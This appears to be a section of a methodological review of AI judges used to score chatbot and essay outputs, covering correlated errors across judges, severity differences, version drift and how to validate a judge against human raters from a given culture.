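Averaging over different AI judges removes the errors on which they differ, but not those they share. Suppose Egyptian raters would give model A an average of 4.0 and model B 3.5, because B treats a religious question they consider settled as open. Three AI judges do not mark B down for this, and each gives A 3.7 and B 4.0. Because their scores are identical, every variance component for disagreement between the judges is zero and the generalizability coefficient is 1, even though they rank the models in the opposite order from the Egyptian raters.

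The analysis counts the bias as a real difference between models, and only ratings from people can reveal it, as with the shared preference for long answers in Kishore's simulation.

The religious example is invented, but the bias is plausible. Arabic speakers mentioned secular or Western framing in 28% of their reasons for giving Gemini 3.1 low scores and 33% of those for GPT-5. The 21 models Zhang and colleagues studied also gave mostly secular answers in English. Models that write such answers may not penalise them when acting as judges, though neither study tested this.

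Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much AI judges' errors overlap. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one sentence followed from another. Kohli counted a verdict as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The number of independent judges that k judges are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

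where $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.391 on the main dataset, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 2.6.

All nine AI judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If the judges were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they matched the human majority 91% of the time. Disagreement between AI judges is therefore an imperfect way to find items for people to check.

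These questions were about logic and language, so the overlap could be larger or smaller on cultural questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar problem in other datasets, where ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. It also found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors.

Panels can still be useful. On Chatbot Arena, averaging five-point scores across three judges and five wordings raised agreement with individual human votes from 67.0% to 72.5%. In Kohli's data, the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better, but an evaluator can identify that judge only by comparing the candidates' judgments with people's.

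### AI essay scorers

Essay scoring allows a direct comparison between AI and human raters. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao had seven AI judges, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score the AP Chinese texts described earlier. With two raters and two tasks of each type, the generalizability coefficient was 0.71 for AI judges and 0.81 for human raters.

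The AI judges differed less in severity than the two people did, but they disagreed more about which students wrote better. One person and two AI judges gave more reliable scores than three AI judges. But for emails, adding a second AI judge to a panel of one person and one AI lowered reliability, because the person's share of the average fell from half to a third.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) found much larger differences in severity. Twelve AI judges scored 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human reference scores, and the harshest averaged 189 points below. Each judge's scores still correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, so correlation alone would not have revealed the differences in severity. On English essays, the AI judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of the scale, while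 two trained people differed by about 1%.

The two studies may differ on severity because Song and colleagues gave their AI judges sample texts for several score levels, while Sunkavalli's judges relied on a written rubric. The samples could have led Song's judges to apply a common standard.

Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data, and reported the failures too. One hypothesis concerned halo, the tendency for an overall impression to influence scores for separate qualities. The planned comparison suggested that AI judges showed more halo than trained people. But AI judges showed less halo than people when both scored the same English essays on the same qualities, so the question remains open. Asking for each quality's score in a separate request roughly halved the halo.

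A new version of an AI judge can also score higher or lower than the old one. All five version changes that Sunkavalli examined shifted the average score, and the move from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered it by 133 points. A developer who switched judge versions between testing an old chatbot and a new one could mistake such a shift for a decline in the chatbot. Having both versions score the same 20 essays would have reliably detected four of the five shifts.

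Adjusting an AI judge's average to match human scores on 100 essays reduced its typical error from 191 points to 160. Using only ten essays reduced it to 167. Most of the remaining error came from disagreement about particular essays, which no fixed correction can remove. With a pass mark of 600, one severe judge failed 56% of all essays despite human scores high enough to pass. Correction cut this to 10%, but the judge then passed another 16% that should have failed.

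### Consistency is not agreement with people

Most of Sunkavalli's AI judges reproduced their own scores well enough to reach a dependability of 0.80 with a single run, and the rest needed two. But on three of the four sets of English essays, even the best AI judge was further from a trained rater's scores than a second trained rater was.

In Kishore's simulated data, the reliability of one AI judge depended on how it was measured. Five runs with the same instructions had a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.93, but the generalizability coefficient for a single run was 0.74 when other models and other wordings of the instructions counted as possible replacements. Using five runs of one model raised the coefficient to 0.78, and using one run from each of three models raised it to 0.87.

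High agreement among AI judges and among people doesn't guarantee that the two groups agree with each other. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six AI judges score 150 items on three scales. Each panel's average scores had a reliability of about 0.95 on every scale, so the two averages should also have agreed at about 0.95 if noise within the panels were the only source of disagreement. Instead, they agreed at 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 5, 0.84 from 0 to 100, and 0.81 from 0 to 10.

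Agreement between the panels depended much more on the type of task than on the scale. On the 0-to-5 scale, it was 0.86 for toxicity and 0.89 for moral choices, but only 0.58 for the quality of summaries and 0.52 for open-ended chatbot answers. The results for toxicity and moral choices are encouraging for safety work, but each is based on only 25 items and ratings from 12 graduate students. Li and colleagues did not test whether the AI judges would agree equally well with people from other cultures.

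### A human sample for testing a substitute

A developer who wants an AI judge to replace raters in a particular country needs to compare it with more than one person from that country. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) checked its AI judges against one native speaker in each of seven countries, so a mismatch could reflect either an error by the AI judge or that person's own views.

A more informative test could use 200 responses and 50 people per culture, with each person rating 20 responses. That gives 1,000 ratings per culture and five per response. The two numbers serve different purposes:

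- **Responses** determine how precisely the test measures whether the AI judge and people rate the same responses highly. A correlation of 0.70 has a 95% interval from 0.62 to 0.76 with 200 responses, and from 0.50 to 0.83 with 40.
- **People** determine how well it detects an AI judge that is too harsh or too lenient. With the rater severity from the invented evaluation, five people would leave a margin of at least 0.44 points on a five-point scale. With 50 people and 200 responses, the margin would be about 0.2 if the gap between AI and human scores varied between responses with a standard deviation of 1.

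The responses should come from several chatbots, because the AI judge may favour some of them, and should cover subjects that were not in its training data. They should also include many contested cases. About 94% of the answers in Messing's sample were safe, so a judge that labelled every answer safe would have been right that often. Because contested cases would then be overrepresented, the overall result would need the same kind of reweighting as a two-stage evaluation.

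Studies should report results for each culture separately, since an average over Ochieng and colleagues' five communities would have hidden the failure for the AmaXhosa. A second pool of people from the same country would show how much agreement is achievable. It also helps to test how well raters from another country predict the local verdicts. Telling an AI judge to imitate Indians adds nothing if Americans predict Indian verdicts better than the judge does.

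The developer can look for shared biases by subtracting the human average from the AI score for each response and checking whether the gap depends on features such as length, language or religious content. In Kishore's simulation, this check showed that AI judges gave 0.23 points more for every 9.5 extra words, although their scores correlated with the human average at 0.88.

If the AI judge fails the test for a culture, combining its scores with human ratings may still reduce the number of human ratings needed, but only to a limited extent. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.
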